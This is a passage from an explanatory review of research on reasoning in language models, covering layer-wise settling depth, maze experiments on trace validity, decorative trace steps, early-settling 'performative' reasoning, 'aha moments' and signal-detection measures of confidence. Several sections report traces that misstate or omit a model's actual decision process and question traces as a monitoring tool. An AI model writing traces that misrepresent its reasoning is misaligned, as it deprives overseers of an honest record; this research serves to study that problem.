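
### Choosing among 48 answers

Comparing answers to the same question avoids this problem. A common way to improve accuracy is majority voting, in which a model answers a question many times and the most frequent answer wins. Chen and colleagues started 48 answers per question, calculated the deep-thinking ratio after the first 50 tokens, and let only the 24 answers with the highest ratios continue and vote. For gpt-oss-120b at medium effort, the accuracies were:

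| Benchmark | All 48 answers | Half with the highest self-certainty | Half with the highest deep-thinking ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 92.7% | 87.3% | 94.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 92.7% | 91.3% | 93.3% |
| HMMT 2025 | 80.0% | 78.0% | 80.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 73.8% | 76.0% | 74.7% |

On AIME 2025, selecting answers by the deep-thinking ratio used about 155,000 tokens per problem instead of 308,000. The reduction comes from abandoning half the answers, and selection by self-certainty reduced token use by as much. The two methods differ in which half they keep. Selection by the ratio did better than selection by self-certainty on mathematics but worse on GPQA-Diamond. With a smaller Qwen3 model, it did better on all four benchmarks.

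The gain over ordinary voting is small. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so two percentage points is an average of 0.6 more problems solved per trial, over ten trials. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because another table in the paper lists 90.0% for ordinary voting on the same benchmark with the same amount of compute.

Surprisingly, 50 tokens are enough. In the two sample answers that Chen and colleagues print, the model spends the first 50 tokens restating a geometry problem and starting to set up coordinates. The full answers have ratios of 13.9% and 19.0%, which would mean about seven and ten deep-thinking tokens out of 50. Openings of 100 to 2,000 tokens gave accuracies of 92.0% to 92.7%, no better than ordinary voting in the main comparison. The ratio in the first 50 tokens may identify promising starts, but it can't measure how much effort the model will put into the rest of the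 answer.

### Late settling and effort

Settling depth is the layer at which a model's provisional prediction comes to resemble its final one. Even if it predicts accuracy, it does not measure effort, because a standard transformer runs every layer for every token. A token that settles at layer 35 takes as much computation as one that settles at layer 5.

The ratio measures the concentration of deep-thinking tokens, whereas effort in the ordinary sense would be closer to their total. The wrong sample answer has 27,724 tokens and the right one has 3,725. Multiplying each length by its ratio gives about 3,850 deep-thinking tokens in the wrong answer and 710 in the right one. If each of these tokens represents hard thinking, the model did more of it in the wrong answer.

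The ratio also falls as the effort setting rises, which is a serious limitation for a measure of effort. On AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond, gpt-oss-120b had its highest ratios at the low setting and its lowest at the high setting, even though it was more accurate there. Chen and colleagues suggest that at higher settings the model spreads its computation over more tokens, each of which needs less revision in the deep layers. They add that the ratio may not be comparable between models or settings.

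A simpler explanation for the correlation with accuracy is that the ratio partly measures what kind of text the model writes. In one of the paper's examples, words such as "and" and "is" settle early, while answers and the symbols after "+" or "=" settle late. A trace that goes straight to the calculation would therefore have a higher ratio than one full of "maybe" and "wait". Comparing settling depths only among numbers, or only among function words, would show how much of the correlation remains.

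The deep-thinking ratio's correlation with accuracy also depends on the distance measure. For gpt-oss-120b at medium effort on AIME 2025, the correlation was 0.869 with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, 0.633 with the angle between the activations, and −0.698 with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Chen and colleagues attribute the negative correlation to numerical instability. They used a threshold of 0.5 for all three measures even though the scales differ, so the angle and the Kullback-Leibler divergence might do better with other thresholds. No independent replication of the ratio seems to have appeared yet.

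### Misreading the early layers

The output matrix fits the activations of the last layer, and earlier layers may store the same information in a different form. A prediction that looks unsettled may only be hard to read. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, therefore use a tuned lens, which first adjusts each layer's activations with a small transformation trained to reproduce the final prediction:

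adjusted activations = A(l) h(t,l) + b(l)

Each layer has its own matrix A(l) and vector b(l). The two methods give opposite results for the early layers. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, a small open model, more than 75% of the tuned lens's top predictions are among the ten most common tokens, such as "the", while the plain output matrix mostly predicts rare tokens.

A trained lens could introduce its own bias towards common words. Gupta and colleagues tested this by training a lens in which the token "the" had a thousandth of its usual influence. "The" was still the second most frequent prediction in the early layers, which suggests that the bias is in the model.

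Misreading probably affects the deep-thinking ratio less than it would affect an average settling depth. The ratio depends only on whether a token settles before the late layers, and the plain output matrix is more accurate in those layers. The quality of the late readings may still vary between models. Chen and colleagues' formula also omits the normalisation step that models apply before the output matrix, perhaps only for brevity.

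### How models use their layers

Gupta and colleagues describe the process as guessing and refining. Early layers tend to predict common words, and later layers replace about 80% of these guesses with words that fit the context. Determiners such as "the" first become the top prediction at around layer 5 on average, and nouns and verbs nearer layer 20. When Pythia-6.9B recalls a fact whose answer has three tokens, such as "New York City", the first token emerges at around layer 27, the second at 20 and the third at 12. "City" is easy to predict once the model has written "New York". Using the last crossing instead of the first gave a similar pattern, so the lenient definition of settling may not matter much.

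An experiment by Gupta and colleagues supports part of this account. They took activations from a model judging whether a sentence was positive or negative and inserted them into the same model while it answered a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter from A to D when they swapped activations at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did so at a later one. In three of four models, the layer where the answers switched matched the tuned lens's estimate of when the model had narrowed its predictions to the available options.

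Gupta and colleagues conclude that models use more depth for more complex predictions. Csordás, Manning and Potts (*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, 2025) reach a different conclusion from experiments in which they skipped layers. In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the first half of the network changed the computations in later layers, including those for later tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half affected the current prediction but, except for a few layers at the very top, had little effect on later tokens. The second half therefore seems mostly to adjust the probabilities of the next token, without producing intermediate results for later use.

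They also calculated a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's influence e(l) on later tokens:

d = Σ_l l · e(l) / Σ_m e(m)

The score did not rise with difficulty, either for mathematics problems or for questions that required the model to combine more facts. It should have risen if harder problems needed deeper processing. These tests used only 20 examples per level, so they could have missed a small effect. The result also may not hold for every transformer, because small models that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on mathematics used more layers for later steps of a calculation.

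The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. A noun can emerge later than "the" even if the model uses its layers the same way for easy and hard problems. The deep-thinking ratio counts tokens that settle in the last 15% of the network, where the model appears to be mostly choosing between possible next tokens. Late settling would then mean that the choice stayed open longer, not that the model went through a longer chain of reasoning.

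### Hesitation in people and models

Settling depth may still indicate which questions are difficult. In *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) compared human response times with changes between layers during a single prediction, rather than with the length of a trace as in studies such as Arthur's. They used 18 language models and two vision models.

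One task was to name the capital of a country or American state. For Illinois, the correct answer is Springfield, but Chicago is more famous. Hu and colleagues subtracted the log-probability of the wrong answer from that of the correct one at each layer. On such questions, the wrong answer was more probable in the middle layers of OLMo-2 13B, a medium-sized model, and the correct one was more probable later. The wrong answer was more probable throughout the small GPT-2, while the correct one was more probable throughout Llama 3.1 405B.

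They turned these patterns into two measures. "Time to decision" is the layer from which the model consistently favours the correct answer, a stricter definition of settling than the one in the deep-thinking ratio. "Change of mind" is how strongly the model favoured the wrong answer before switching to the correct one. For example, if the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the wrong answer falls to −2 in a middle layer and ends at +3, the change of mind is 2. Both measures were generally higher for questions with a tempting wrong answer, but change of mind was not higher for syllogisms or for questions about a person whose gender was unexpected for their profession.

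Hu and colleagues then tested whether changes between layers helped predict human behaviour. In one experiment, 56 people typed the capitals while the researchers recorded every keystroke, including corrections. In another, the researchers tracked how far 108 people moved the mouse towards "fish" before classifying a whale as a mammal. Adding a measure of change between layers to the model's final probabilities often improved predictions of people's accuracy, response times and mouse movements. However, many individual correlations were close to zero, and larger models did not always predict people better. The plain output matrix and the tuned lens gave similar results for the models where the researchers could compare them.

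Language models and human brains also process language in a somewhat similar order. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (Raugel, Rapin and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models with brain recordings of people listening to ten hours of an audiobook. Early layers corresponded best to early brain responses, and deeper layers to later ones.

These findings make it reasonable to treat layers as something like time, but they support settling depth as a measure of the question's demand more than of the model's effort. A tempting wrong answer makes a question harder for both people and models. A person can respond by trying harder, but a standard model uses the same number of layers for the question about Illinois as for the one about France.

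### Decoding effort from activations

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, claim to have found effort allocation directly in the activations. They gave four Qwen3 models and Llama-4-Scout the same questions with two openings. One was "Answer immediately. Give only the final answer", and the other told the model to take its time and show all its reasoning. They trained a probe to distinguish the two openings from the activations at the last token of the prompt. For the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the probe was 100% accurate from the first layer onwards.

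The probe read these activations before the model had written anything, so it could succeed by detecting the words of the instruction. Perfect accuracy after one layer makes this especially likely. Carlon and colleagues' probe similarly identified a stated token limit, even though the limit had little effect on how long the model reasoned.

As a control, Li and colleagues applied their probes to factual questions from another benchmark without retraining them. The effort probes were 88% accurate with the 14-billion-parameter model and 72% accurate with the 30-billion-parameter one. But the new prompts used the same openings as the training prompts, so the test shows only that the probes worked with different questions. Instructions with the same meaning but different wording would have been a better control. The figures for the two largest models may also rest on very few examples. Those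 models' original probe accuracies are all multiples of one seventh, which is consistent with a test set of seven, and their transfer scores are all multiples of a quarter.

Li and colleagues also used activation steering, adding the direction associated with short answers while the 30-billion-parameter model solved arithmetic word problems. The average response fell from 686 words to 491, and accuracy rose from 81% to 88%, a difference of one correct answer out of 16 questions. The direction therefore probably influences length, at least in this model, but the experiment did not compare it with a random direction of the same size. In the 14-billion-parameter model and Llama-4-Scout, the overall effect on the researchers' score for concise writing was the opposite.

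A direction that shortens answers could represent an instruction to be brief rather than how much work a problem needs. To test whether the model is allocating effort, researchers could remove all instructions about length and see whether the probe predicts how much the model writes about each problem, after accounting for the problem's length and difficulty.

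## Whether a reasoning trace records the reasoning

A reasoning trace could help a model reach its answer without describing the model's computation, even though it reads like a person working through a problem on paper, as Yueqing Hu argued in a letter about response times. To find out whether a trace records the computation, researchers need to know whether its steps are correct and whether changing them would change the answer. Both are hard to establish for a model like R1, which can write pages of ordinary English about a small problem.

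### Mazes with a checkable trace

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, avoided this difficulty by training small models to solve mazes and write traces that a program could check. Each maze was a 30-by-30 grid of cells, some of them walls. The model had to list moves from a start cell to a goal.

The traces came from A* (pronounced "A star"), a standard search algorithm. A* keeps an open list of cells that it has found but not yet explored, and gives each cell a score:

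f = g + h

Here g is the number of steps from the start to the cell, and h is the distance from the cell to the goal, ignoring walls. Suppose the start is in column 1, row 3, and the goal is in column 2, row 5. The neighbouring cell in row 4 has g = 1 and h = 2, so its score is 3. The one in row 2 has g = 1 and h = 4, so its score is 5. A* explores the cell with the lowest score, moves it to a closed list, adds its free neighbours to the open list, and repeats until it reaches the goal. The trace is a log of these operations.

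The researchers took the design of Qwen2.5, a small open language model, and reduced its vocabulary to 944 tokens, which left about 380 million parameters. They started with random weights and trained the model only on 500,000 mazes, each with its A* trace and a correct path. A program checked each new trace by carrying out the logged operations in order. It rejected the trace at the first illegal operation, such as exploring a wall or closing a cell that was not on the open list, or if the trace led to a different path from the one the model gave.

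The model found a correct path in 79.9% of new mazes of the type used in training, and 97.7% of these correct answers had a valid trace. A second model, trained on grids with randomly placed walls, solved 56.2% of new grids, and 81.1% of its correct answers had a valid trace. Correct answers were less likely to have a valid trace on harder problems. A model trained on mazes whose A* traces had 1,000 to 3,500 tokens solved only 16.2% of mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500, and nearly half of these correct answers followed an invalid trace.

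For familiar mazes, a valid trace was a good sign of a correct answer, so Valmeekam and colleagues go too far in concluding that it does not reliably predict one. Their figures imply that, over five types of test maze, about 98% of the first model's valid traces came with a correct path, compared with about 3% of its invalid ones. Part of that gap comes from the checker, which rejects any trace that doesn't match the path, and from two types of maze that the model never solved.

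### Traces from other mazes

The more surprising experiment tested whether the traces had to be about the right maze at all. Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled the traces in the training data, so that each maze came with its own correct path but with the A* trace of an unrelated maze. They then trained new models on this material:

| Training mazes | Traces in training | Solved, same type of maze | Solved, cave-like mazes |
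|---|---|---|---|
| Branching, no loops | None | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Branching, no loops | Correct | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Branching, no loops | From other mazes | 83.3% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | Correct | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| Random walls | From other mazes | 89.1% | 95.4% |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, yet they did about as well as the others or much better. A repeat of the random-walls experiment with different starting values gave a similar result. Training on a mix of the two kinds of trace worked less well than training on either alone, so the researchers suggested that a consistent pattern in the traces matters more than their meaning.

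Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct paths did not reliably make the traces more valid. It raised the random-walls model's accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct answers with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. For the branching-maze model, that share stayed at about 97% to 98%.

A reasoning trace can be useful even if it isn't about the problem the model is solving. One likely reason is that the model can use the extra passes to work on one maze while it writes about another. The usefulness of unrelated traces does not show that a model trained on correct traces ignores them, because two models can reach the same accuracy in different ways. A direct test would be to change a valid trace halfway through and check whether the model's path changes too.

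### Trace length in the maze models

In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of model to test whether traces get longer as problems get harder. They defined difficulty as the number of operations A* needs. A model trained on branching mazes solved five of the 100 grids without walls that they gave it. On some of the easiest grids, it generated tokens until it reached the 32,000-token limit.

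On new branching mazes, trace length rose with difficulty. Valmeekam and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.98 between the length of the model's trace and that of A*. The ordinary correlation was only 0.40, perhaps because a few traces were far too long. On the random-walls grids, both correlations were 0.02.

Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length depends on how closely a problem resembles the training data, not on how much computation it requires. But the model solved none of the random-walls grids, so the results also fit a simpler explanation, that length increases with difficulty on problems the model can solve. The training also gave this model examples of the right length to copy, which R1's trial-and-error training did not. Still, the empty grids show that a very long trace on a trivial problem can mean the model is failing to solve it.

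### From mazes to pretrained models

Large reasoning models learn from vast amounts of human text before anyone trains them to reason, so they may use their traces differently. Valmeekam and colleagues looked into this by training Qwen3-8B, an ordinary pretrained model, on 50,000 branching mazes with A* traces written in English:

| Traces in training | Branching mazes | Mazes with long corridors | Cave-like mazes |
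|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% |
| Correct | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% |
| From other mazes | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% |

In the table, swapped traces were slightly worse than no traces on the first two types of maze and much worse on the third, while correct traces added 21 points on the mazes with long corridors. The researchers describe these results as largely consistent with those from the small models, but they seem to differ more than that description implies.

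Grade-school mathematics provides further evidence that the maze results have limits. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) repeated the swapping experiment with arithmetic word problems, whose traces are step-by-step derivations. The model trained on swapped traces fell sharply behind models trained on correct ones as problems required more operations. This makes sense if the model uses its trace as working memory, because an irrelevant trace contains none of the intermediate results the problem requires.

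### The case against calling it thinking

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), whose group at Arizona State University ran the maze experiments, argue in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* that the usual names for this text are mistaken. They prefer "intermediate tokens" or "derivational traces" because, in their view, "thinking" implies that a reader can follow how the model reached its answer, that correct steps go with correct answers, and that a longer trace means more effort.

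They cite the maze results as evidence against the last two of these. They also trained Llama and Qwen models to answer questions in smaller steps that a program could check. The models often gave correct answers after incorrect steps, and training on incorrect steps with correct answers worked better than training on correct steps. Traces in R1's style were the most useful for training other models, but people rated them the least interpretable.

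The main harm Kambhampati and colleagues describe is false trust. In another of the group's studies, people who saw a trace or a summary of one were more likely to accept the model's answer, whether or not it was correct. The researchers also think the name misleads developers. For example, an early version of DeepSeek's R1 wrote traces that mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek retrained it to write more readable ones, and its accuracy fell. Kambhampati and colleagues also warn against relying on traces to monitor models for dangerous behaviour, and recommend having people or programs check the answers directly.

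Kambhampati and colleagues accept that a trace can have a meaning people understand, but claim that it need not, and that any such meaning may be a coincidence inherited from human text. They make an exception for tool calls, such as a request to run a program, because something outside the model has to be able to interpret them.

The finding about trust is worrying even if models do use their traces, since a model can follow its written steps to a wrong answer. It is less clear that a new name would help, because the study varied whether people saw the trace but not what it was called. People might find a confidently worded trace just as persuasive if it were called "intermediate tokens".

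### Partial traces and decisive steps

Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, offer the most direct evidence that a trace's content matters in large models. They took traces from five open models, including gpt-oss-120b, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut each trace at every tenth of its length, gave the partial trace back to the model, and made it answer immediately. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose from 31–42% with no trace to 49–73% with the full trace.

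To separate content from length and style, they replaced the trace with other text of the same length:

| Text given to the model | Change in accuracy, compared with no trace |
|---|---|
| Its own trace | +18.1 to +33.1 points |
| The same tokens in random order | +0.3 to +10.8 points |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 points |
| A trace from another question | −18.4 to +3.0 points |

Swapped traces were useless or harmful for these models, though not for the small maze models. This is probably because these models were not trained to work with irrelevant traces. Their usual training leads them to use what is in the text, so a trace about something else misleads them.

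The traces may help partly because they contain the answer. Accuracy rose fastest between 60% and 100% of the trace, where the model has often already written its conclusion and only needs to copy it. Removing every statement of the answer from the partial traces would show how much the earlier steps contribute. Ballon and colleagues also note that they did not test whether a trace describes the model's internal computation.

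A finer test changes one step at a time. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, altered the numbers in a single step and measured how the probability of the model's original answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too:

score = ½ (|p₁ − p₂| + |p₃ − p₄|)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities with the step intact and with it altered when the earlier steps are intact, and p₃ and p₄ are the same probabilities when the earlier steps are altered. Suppose altering the step lowers the probability from 95% to 90% when the earlier steps are intact, and from 60% to 20% when they are altered. The score is then half of 0.05 + 0.40, or 0.225. The second comparison matters because the model may need a correct step to reach the answer when the rest of the trace is wrong, even if it could otherwise do without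 that step.

Most steps scored close to zero. For a small model trained on R1's traces, only 6.4% of steps on AIME problems scored above 0.3. On MATH, an easier set of problems, nearly 60% of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B and nearly 30% of those from Nemotron3-Super-120B scored 0.005 or less. Zhao and colleagues call these low-scoring steps decorative. In some of them, the model appears to check its own work. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it.

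The method is better at finding steps that matter than at ruling steps out, because a low score does not prove that a step had no role when the model wrote it. If two steps contain the same intermediate result, changing only one may have little effect, even though the answer depends on having at least one of them. Scores will also be low for every step if the model could have solved the problem without writing a trace.

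Sometimes a model's answer doesn't follow from its reasoning trace. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examined 697 counting-task traces that ended in a wrong answer. In 434 of them, a reader could not derive the model's answer from the trace. Some of these traces were cut short, but in others the text contradicted the answer or the model endorsed a number that had appeared before any counting began.

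### When a model settles on its answer

A trace could also be a poor record of the reasoning if the model settles on an answer early and keeps writing. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for this in R1 and gpt-oss-120b by trying to predict the model's final choice at each point in a trace. They applied a probe to the activations from all the tokens so far, used a prompt to force the model to answer immediately, and had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judge from the text whether the first model had reached an answer.

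On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests knowledge, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, long before Gemini could identify the answer from the text. For example, when R1 had to explain the term "New World Order", the probe gave one option a probability of over 90% before R1 had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On the harder GPQA-Diamond questions, all three predictions started near chance, and for R1 they improved at about the same rate.

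Boppana and colleagues call the extra text on easy questions performative, which suggests a show for an audience. A simpler explanation is that training rewards correct answers and does little to discourage unnecessary text. Checking can also be useful after a model settles on an answer early, because someone who is 90% sure may still find a mistake. In practice, the checking changed few results. Stopping R1 once the probe's confidence reached 95% cut token use on MMLU-Redux by 68% and kept 97% of the accuracy.

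Token counts can understate a model's work as well as overstate it. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that recent models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

Probes for early answers may detect the word a model is about to write rather than the answer it has settled on. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on puzzles with several candidate answers. They read the activations of Qwen3.5-4B just before it first named a wrong candidate. One probe identified the candidate it was about to name 96.6% of the time, compared with 23.4% by chance. A probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, close to its chance level of 18.6%.

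The objection probably doesn't overturn the result for easy questions. Han and colleagues also ran a test closer to that of Boppana and colleagues, using Qwen3-8B on MMLU with reasoning on. They could read the final answer much more strongly than the next option the model mentioned. They could not determine whether the model, the task or the type of probe caused the difference.

The point at which a model's decision becomes predictable also varies between tasks. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained probes to predict a model's decision at several points in its trace. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes scored between 0.64 and 0.68 through the first three quarters of the trace, which was no better than predicting from the text alone. At the end they scored 0.976. By contrast, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could sometimes predict, before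 a model wrote its first reasoning token, whether it would call a tool.

Esakkiraja and colleagues then used activation steering to push the model towards the opposite decision. This changed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark, and the trace often justified the new choice. In those cases the steering had caused the decision, so the reasons in the trace were at best incomplete.

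### "Aha moments"

In a well-known passage from DeepSeek's report on R1, an early version of the model got partway through a problem, wrote something like "Wait... let's re-evaluate" and started again. DeepSeek's researchers called this an "aha moment" and presented it as a sign that the model had learned to rethink its approach.

Kambhampati and colleagues reject this interpretation. A person's "aha" marks a sudden change in their mental state. They argue that a language model has no such state, and that the forward pass after "aha" differs from the one before only in having one more token of input. But one more token can change the activations considerably, so researchers can measure whether such phrases accompany a real change.

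d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, examined more than a million traces from small Qwen and Llama models, which they trained on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles. GPT-4o labelled the traces in which the model abandoned one strategy for another, and its labels agreed well with human judgments. Only 6.3% of traces contained such a change. In mathematics, the smallest model was correct in 14.4% of traces with a change and 32.7% of those without one. Harder problems explain some of this gap, but traces with a change were still about eight points less accurate when the researchers compared attempts at the same problem.

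As with long traces, the attempt may have been failing before the model changed course. Even so, the phrases are a poor sign of insight, at least in these small models. The evidence on R1 is unclear because d'Aliberti and Ribeiro put the share of its traces that change course at no more than 0.25% in one part of their paper and 4.96% in another.

Asking the model to reconsider worked better. When the researchers ran the smallest model again with this instruction added, its accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. It corrected 50,574 wrong answers and changed 23,500 right ones to wrong. The researchers didn't test a neutral request to continue, which might have helped as much.

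Boppana and colleagues compared such phrases with their probe's confidence. In 215 of 522 R1 traces on MMLU-Redux, the probe was at least 90% confident in one answer from start to finish. Reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking made up 2.0% of the steps in these traces and 4.5% in the rest. The paper's summary says they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in confidence, but a rate about twice as high doesn't support this.

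The timing was also inconsistent. R1 reconsidered about twice as often shortly after the probe's confidence shifted on MMLU-Redux, but not on GPQA-Diamond. In gpt-oss-120b, phrases such as "wait" tended to come before the shifts, so writing them may have helped cause the change. The results also depended heavily on how large a shift the researchers required and how many steps they allowed between the shift and the phrase. A "wait" is therefore weak evidence that the model was uncertain about the question, and weaker evidence that it changed its answer at that point.

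## Scoring confidence with methods from perception research

Words such as "wait" are a poor guide to a model's uncertainty, so researchers often measure its confidence instead. Some judge how informative that confidence is using signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how well people detect faint sounds and lights. The theory separates how well someone does a task from how well their confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

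### Token probabilities and stated ratings

Researchers can take a model's confidence from its token probabilities or ask it for a rating. For a multiple-choice question, they can use the probability that the model assigns to the letter it chooses. For a written answer, Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, averages the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens:

confidence = (1/L) Σ log p(i)

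Here L is the number of tokens in the answer and p(i) is the probability of the i-th token. An answer with two tokens, at 90% and 40%, has an average log probability of −0.51, the same as two tokens at 60% each. Dividing by L stops long answers from seeming less certain merely because they contain more tokens. But token probabilities also depend on wording. Even when a model can identify a person, it may split the probability between the surname and the full name.

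Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found a way around this in 2022. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) describes their method: the model answers the question, then judges in a separate prompt whether that answer is true. Its confidence is the probability it gives to "true" as opposed to "false". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Kadavath and colleagues found models' scores well calibrated on various kinds of multiple-choice question.

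Many companies don't let users see token probabilities, so researchers often ask models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested this method on six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with questions on knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. The models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible ratings, mostly round numbers. Each model's three most common ratings covered between 78.2% and 92.1% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 68.4% of its answers a rating of 100, but only 79% of those were right.

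Stated ratings and token probabilities can therefore give different impressions of the same model. Stated ratings are usually too high. Cacioli also cites a 2025 study by Mark Steyvers and colleagues in which token probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than stated ratings did.

### Calibration and sensitivity

A common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, such as 80% to 90%, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers:

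error = Σ_b (n_b / N) |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total number of answers. A perfectly calibrated model has an error of 0.

Cacioli points out that confidence ratings can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. If a model gets 70% of questions right and rates its confidence in every answer at 70%, its calibration error is 0, but the ratings don't help a user decide which answers to check.

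Confidence ratings can also be poorly calibrated but still separate right answers from wrong ones. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, imagine someone who rates every right answer at 100% and every wrong one at 99%. A model that did this and got 70% of questions right would have a calibration error of about 0.30, which is very poor, but a user who noticed the pattern could find every mistake.

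The second model has perfect metacognitive sensitivity, and the first has none. Researchers often measure sensitivity by the area under a curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of right answers with high confidence against the share of wrong answers with high confidence, for every possible cutoff for "high". The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The AUC is 0.5 for the first model and 1 for the second. Relabelling the ratings could fix the second model's calibration but could not make the first model's ratings informative.

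### Hits, false alarms and d'

Suppose a listener hears many bursts of noise, half of them with a faint tone hidden inside, and has to say after each burst whether the tone was there. A "yes" is a hit if the tone was there and a false alarm if it wasn't. One listener has a hit rate of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 0.16, so she is right 84% of the time. Another listener, who says "yes" only when he is fairly sure, has a hit rate of 0.50 and a false-alarm rate of 0.023. He is right only 74% of the time, but he may hear the tone just as well as she does.

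Signal detection theory assumes that each burst gives the listener some amount of evidence for a tone. The amount varies from burst to burst along a bell curve, and a tone moves the whole curve upwards. The listener says "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds a cut-off, called the criterion. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is d' (pronounced "d prime"):

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

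The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is 0.99 and z(0.16) is −0.99. The first listener's d' is therefore 0.99 + 0.99, or about 2.0. For the cautious listener, z(0.023) is −2.0, so his d' is 0 + 2.0, also 2.0. They hear equally well and differ only in their criterion:

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The first listener's criterion is 0, and the cautious listener's is 1.0, which means he needs stronger evidence before he says "yes".

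The same formulas work for any task with two possible answers. If a model decides whether film reviews are positive or negative, positive reviews can be treated like the tone. A false alarm is a negative review that the model calls positive.

### Confidence as a second judgment

If the listener also rates her confidence in each answer as high or low, psychologists treat the ratings as a second detection task, in which she has to detect which of her answers are right. The problem is that someone who hears better also has better evidence for these ratings.

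Consider two ideal observers, who use all their evidence when they rate their confidence. Both place their criterion midway between the two curves, and both give a high rating when the evidence is more than one standard deviation from it:

| d' of the ideal observer | Right answers with high confidence | Wrong answers with high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 22% |
| 2 | 59% | 14% |

The second observer seems to have more insight into their own answers only because they hear better. Their AUC would also be higher.

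In 2012, Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau proposed a measure called meta-d' to correct for this. It is the d' that an ideal observer would need to produce the confidence ratings the researchers observed. *metasignal* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, explains meta-d' as a measure of how well confidence tracks accuracy, on the same scale as sensitivity in the original task. Dividing the two gives metacognitive efficiency:

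efficiency = meta-d' / d'

Suppose the first listener, whose d' is 2.0, gives a high rating to 50% of her right answers and 18% of her wrong ones. An ideal observer with the same d' could give high ratings to 50% of right answers and only 9% of wrong ones. Her ratings match those of an ideal observer with a d' of 1.4, so her meta-d' is 1.4 and her ratio is 1.4 / 2.0, or 0.7.

A ratio of 1 means the ratings use all the evidence behind the answers. The ratio can exceed 1 if the person gets new information after answering but before rating the answer, for example by noticing that they pressed the wrong key.

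### Three models on two-choice tasks

Servajean and Servajean calculated this ratio for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. They ran GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting and DeepSeek without reasoning. Each model read one sentence at a time, chose between two answers and rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

In the first task, the models judged whether a sentence or phrase was positive or negative. In the second, they judged whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and in the third, whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. Each model completed 20,000 trials of the first task and 10,000 of each of the others.

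| Task | Measure | GPT-5 | DeepSeek | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | d' | 3.24 | 3.24 | 3.27 |
| | meta-d' / d' | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| | AUC | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | d' | 2.31 | 2.52 | 2.30 |
| | meta-d' / d' | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| | AUC | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Missing "the" | d' | 2.84 | 1.26 | 1.24 |
| | meta-d' / d' | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| | AUC | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

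All nine ratios are clearly below 1, so the ratings never reflected all the information behind the answers. But they reflected much of it, even for Mistral on the third task, where the model gave nearly all its answers one of two ratings.

DeepSeek's ratio hardly changes between the first task (0.69) and the third (0.71), but its AUC falls from 0.80 to 0.57, which on its own would suggest that the model had nearly lost the ability to recognise its mistakes. DeepSeek was much worse at finding a missing "the" than at judging sentiment, so it had less evidence for its ratings, but it used about the same share of that evidence. Across the nine combinations of model and task, the AUC had a rank correlation of 0.9 with d'.

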